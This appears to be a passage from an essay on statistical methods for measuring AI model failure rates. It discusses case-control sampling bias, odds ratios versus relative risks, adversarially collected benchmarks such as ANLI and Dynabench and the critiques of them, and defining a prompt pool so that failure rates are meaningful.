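log odds of failure = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the prompt, each β is the logarithm of that feature's odds ratio, and α sets the base level. Prentice and Pyke (1979) showed in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* that researchers can fit this formula to case-control data as if they had followed a group of people forward in time, and still get valid odds ratios and margins of error.

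Saving different shares of the rejected and accepted answers shifts the base level of failure in a fitted logistic regression. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* shows that if the builders save a share π₁ of the rejected answers and π₀ of the accepted ones, the fitted constant is α + ln(π₁/π₀), where α is the true constant. If π₁ is ten times π₀, the extra term is ln 10. Builders who recorded the two shares can subtract this term and recover the failure rate. *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) confirms that α can't be estimated without them. Within this limit, *Snake Electrocution on Power Distribution Infrastructure in South Korea* uses a case-control model to rank power poles by risk, but doesn't give the probability that a pole will electrocute a snake.

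Model C fails on 30% of long prompts and 11.25% of short ones, so it fails 2.7 times as often on long prompts, even though the odds ratio is 3.4. The two measures are close only when failures are rare. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* describes the *case-base design*, which builders can use to estimate the ratio of failure rates. The design samples the whole pool regardless of outcome. A random tenth of all the prompts would contain about 20 long and 80 short ones. Dividing the ratio of long to short failures (60/90) by the ratio of long to short prompts in the sample (20/80) gives the correct 2.7.

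Testing many features also risks false positives. Someone who tests 40 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level will find two "significant" ones on average. To guard against this, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shuffles each feature's yes/no labels among the examples, which shows how large a difference chance can produce. With the paper's sample sizes, this strict method rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points. Even a confirmed association doesn't prove that the feature causes failures. For example, a model might fail more often on long prompts because more of them are about law.

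### The dispute over collecting failures on purpose

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ANLI benchmark, argued that ordinary language tests were becoming obsolete too quickly. To build it, writers kept trying to fool a model until they succeeded or ran out of tries, and the test sets contain only failures that other people confirmed. The first round's target model therefore scored 0% on that round's test.

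In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) extended the method to a platform with several tasks. They argued that the average case is "much less interesting" than the worst case, which a system must handle if people rely on it for critical work.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the standard tests no longer worked but rejected the remedy of collecting examples on which models fail, which they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A reading test should cover all the skills that reading requires, but filtering out the examples that a target model gets right can remove the skills it has already mastered. A new model could then rank first just by making different mistakes from the target model.

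*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) supports the complaint about ordinary tests. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it covers were saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest yet achieved. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, so expert writing may be an alternative to filtering. However, these benchmarks also differed in age from the others, which could explain the result. Keeping the test data private made little difference to saturation.

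Benchmark builders still select questions that models tend to get wrong, sometimes with extra safeguards. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics questions, each accepted only if at most three of five models answer it correctly. The collection's guidelines rule out tricks such as using the symbol π for a variable so that models mistake it for the number.

Wang and colleagues propose looking for prompts that a model passes about half the time. In their statistical model, the information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is either 5% or 95%, so an almost certain failure gives as little information about a model's exact ability as an almost certain success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues instead for finding out the most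 that models can do, which it considers more important than average performance.

Much of this disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Collecting failures is an efficient way to find weaknesses and see whether later models overcome them. But Bowman and Dahl are right that a score on these failures is a poor measure of the ability the benchmark is named for, because the test leaves out much of what earlier models could already do. Kiela and colleagues themselves recommend adding ordinary examples, preferably natural ones, to cover the average case as well as the worst.

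### Does a failure rate need a natural population?

Someone might object that losing the base failure rate doesn't matter, because no benchmark has a natural population of prompts. Bowman and Dahl make the related point that reading comprehension tests need passages paired with questions, and there is often no natural source of such pairs. Even the questions people ask a real product are limited by what they think it can do.

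A failure rate requires only a defined pool of prompts and the total number in it. In the running example, Model C fails on 15% of the 1,000 prompts, regardless of where those prompts came from.

ANLI shows that such rates can be useful even for a very unnatural pool. Nie and colleagues counted all the examples their writers produced, including those the model got right. For examples based on Wikipedia passages, confirmed failures made up 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third. Each round used a stronger model. If the writers were equally skilled and the passages equally hard in every round, the falling rates show that the models were becoming harder to fool, which the test sets alone couldn't have shown.

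Li calls the stated pool a "declared universe" and gives a formula for comparing two models on it. If the builders discard a share W of the prompts, then

difference on the whole pool = (1 − W) × difference on the kept prompts + W × difference on the discarded prompts.

In the running example with random assignment, W, the share of prompts discarded, is 0.88. Model C's failure rate is higher than A's by 16.7 percentage points on the kept prompts and 4.5 points on the discarded ones, so the overall gap is 0.12 × 16.7 + 0.88 × 4.5, or 6 points. Someone with only the kept prompts knows the 16.7-point gap but not W or the 4.5-point gap.

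Ordinary benchmarks often have poorly defined task pools too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that builders frequently took tasks from existing sources without making sure they represented the ability being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state which population a score describes and what decisions it should inform.

For the examples in the earlier sections, the kept prompts and fresh runs on them support the claims on the left but not those on the right:

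| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| Model C gave answers that a reviewer rejected. | Model C fails on 15% of the prompts in the pool. |
| All three models fail on half of the kept prompts. | All three models fail on half of the prompts that expose a failure in any of them. |
| The new version fails on 38% of the kept prompts, and the old version fails on 41% when asked again. | The new version fixed 62% of the old version's failures. |
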